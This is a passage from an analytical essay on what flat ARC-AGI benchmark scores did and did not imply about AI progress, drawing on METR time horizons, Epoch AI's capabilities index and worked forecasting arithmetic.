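The curve correctly suggested a narrower conclusion, that pretraining alone would not solve ARC soon, and GPT-4.5's results later supported it. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, pretrained models without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

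The mistake was to turn this into a forecast about AI in general. Scores obtained with one method are evidence about that method, and a forecast that covers all methods also needs an estimate of how likely a new one is. Suppose someone in early 2024 had put the chance of an important new method within a year at 25%, given it an even chance of producing a jump, and allowed a 1% chance of a jump without it. The total chance of a jump would be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.01, or about 13%. This is close to the 14% from the rule of succession, though the inputs here are guesses. Almost all of it comes from the possible new method, and the flat curve was not evidence about that.

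The benchmark's creators took the low scores of the first reasoning models on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that AGI needed new ideas. That interpretation is harder to defend here, because no publicly known breakthrough separates those models from the ones that scored more than ten times as much in December 2025. People drew the wrong conclusions from the flat scores about which methods would work as well as when scores would rise, and hidden progress explains those scores better than a need for new ideas does.

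For ARC-AGI-3, the evidence is mixed. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves was literally a missing piece, but OpenAI already used that setting in its own products. In December 2025, ARC Prize expected the new format to require new ideas. Only OpenAI knows whether GPT-6 Astra depended on a new idea.

### Measures that were never flat

If o3-preview's score reflected a sudden change in AI as a whole, broader measures should have departed from their earlier trends at about the same time. Two well-known ones are Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale and adjusts for their difficulty, and the time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time.

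METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index both rose while ARC scores were flat. METR reported in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have quickened in 2024. Epoch AI later found that its index had risen nearly twice as fast since around April 2024, several months before o1-preview and eight months before o3-preview. On these measures, progress that was already under way sped up in 2024, with no leap in December.

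The rise in both composite measures is evidence against the explanation that there was no progress, but weaker evidence than it seems. Chollet could reply that both use tasks in programming, mathematics and general knowledge, where a larger store of patterns helps, so they would have risen even if the ability to adapt had not. Averaging also hides jumps on single benchmarks. If each of 30 benchmarks jumps at a different time, their combined score climbs steadily. The composite measures are therefore good evidence that the models were improving at something through the flat years, but weak evidence about which abilities improved.

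A moderate speed-up in the improvement of general ability would be enough to produce the break in the ARC trend. In the 20-step example, a model improving at a steady pace stays near zero for years and then gains most of its points in a short time. Faster improvement makes that time even shorter.

### Forecasting from a flat curve

When a score is near zero, the most useful response is to find a more sensitive measurement. In mid-2024, a forecaster could have asked how often GPT-4o solved a puzzle in 1,000 attempts, how it did on smaller grids, and whether its wrong answers were wrong in one row or entirely wrong. Greenblatt's results answered some of these questions. For ARC-AGI-3, more sensitive measurements came from the recordings of the games and from a test that kept the model's reasoning.

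Until such evidence is available, the forecast should keep some probability on a jump. The penalty for doing so is small under a common scoring rule, which takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gives a jump a 14% chance every year gets a penalty of about 0.15 for each quiet year and 1.95 for the year of the jump, so five quiet years and a jump add up to 2.7. A forecaster who gives it 0.1% gets almost no penalty in the quiet years and 6.9 in the year of the jump. The second forecaster has a lower total penalty only if the jump takes more than about 32 years to arrive.

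Treating a flat curve as a sign that a jump is due is the opposite error. A 14% chance of a jump means that the next year will most likely be as quiet as the last. Under the rule of succession, the odds of a jump fall as quiet years add up, so a long wait is never by itself a reason to expect one soon.

Once scores start rising from near zero, the earlier flat years are of little use for forecasting. In July 2026, just after GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* said that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. With the Provider Adapter, saturation took eight weeks. It has not happened yet with the standard harness, so a forecast needs to specify the harness as well as the benchmark. The contest scores of autumn 2024 were a similar early sign for ARC-AGI-1.

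Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Models will almost certainly score close to zero on it at first, because the organisers would have little reason to release it otherwise. Those first scores will therefore be almost no evidence of how long the benchmark will last. Partial successes, the effect of extra attempts, and the same models' results with a different harness would be more informative.
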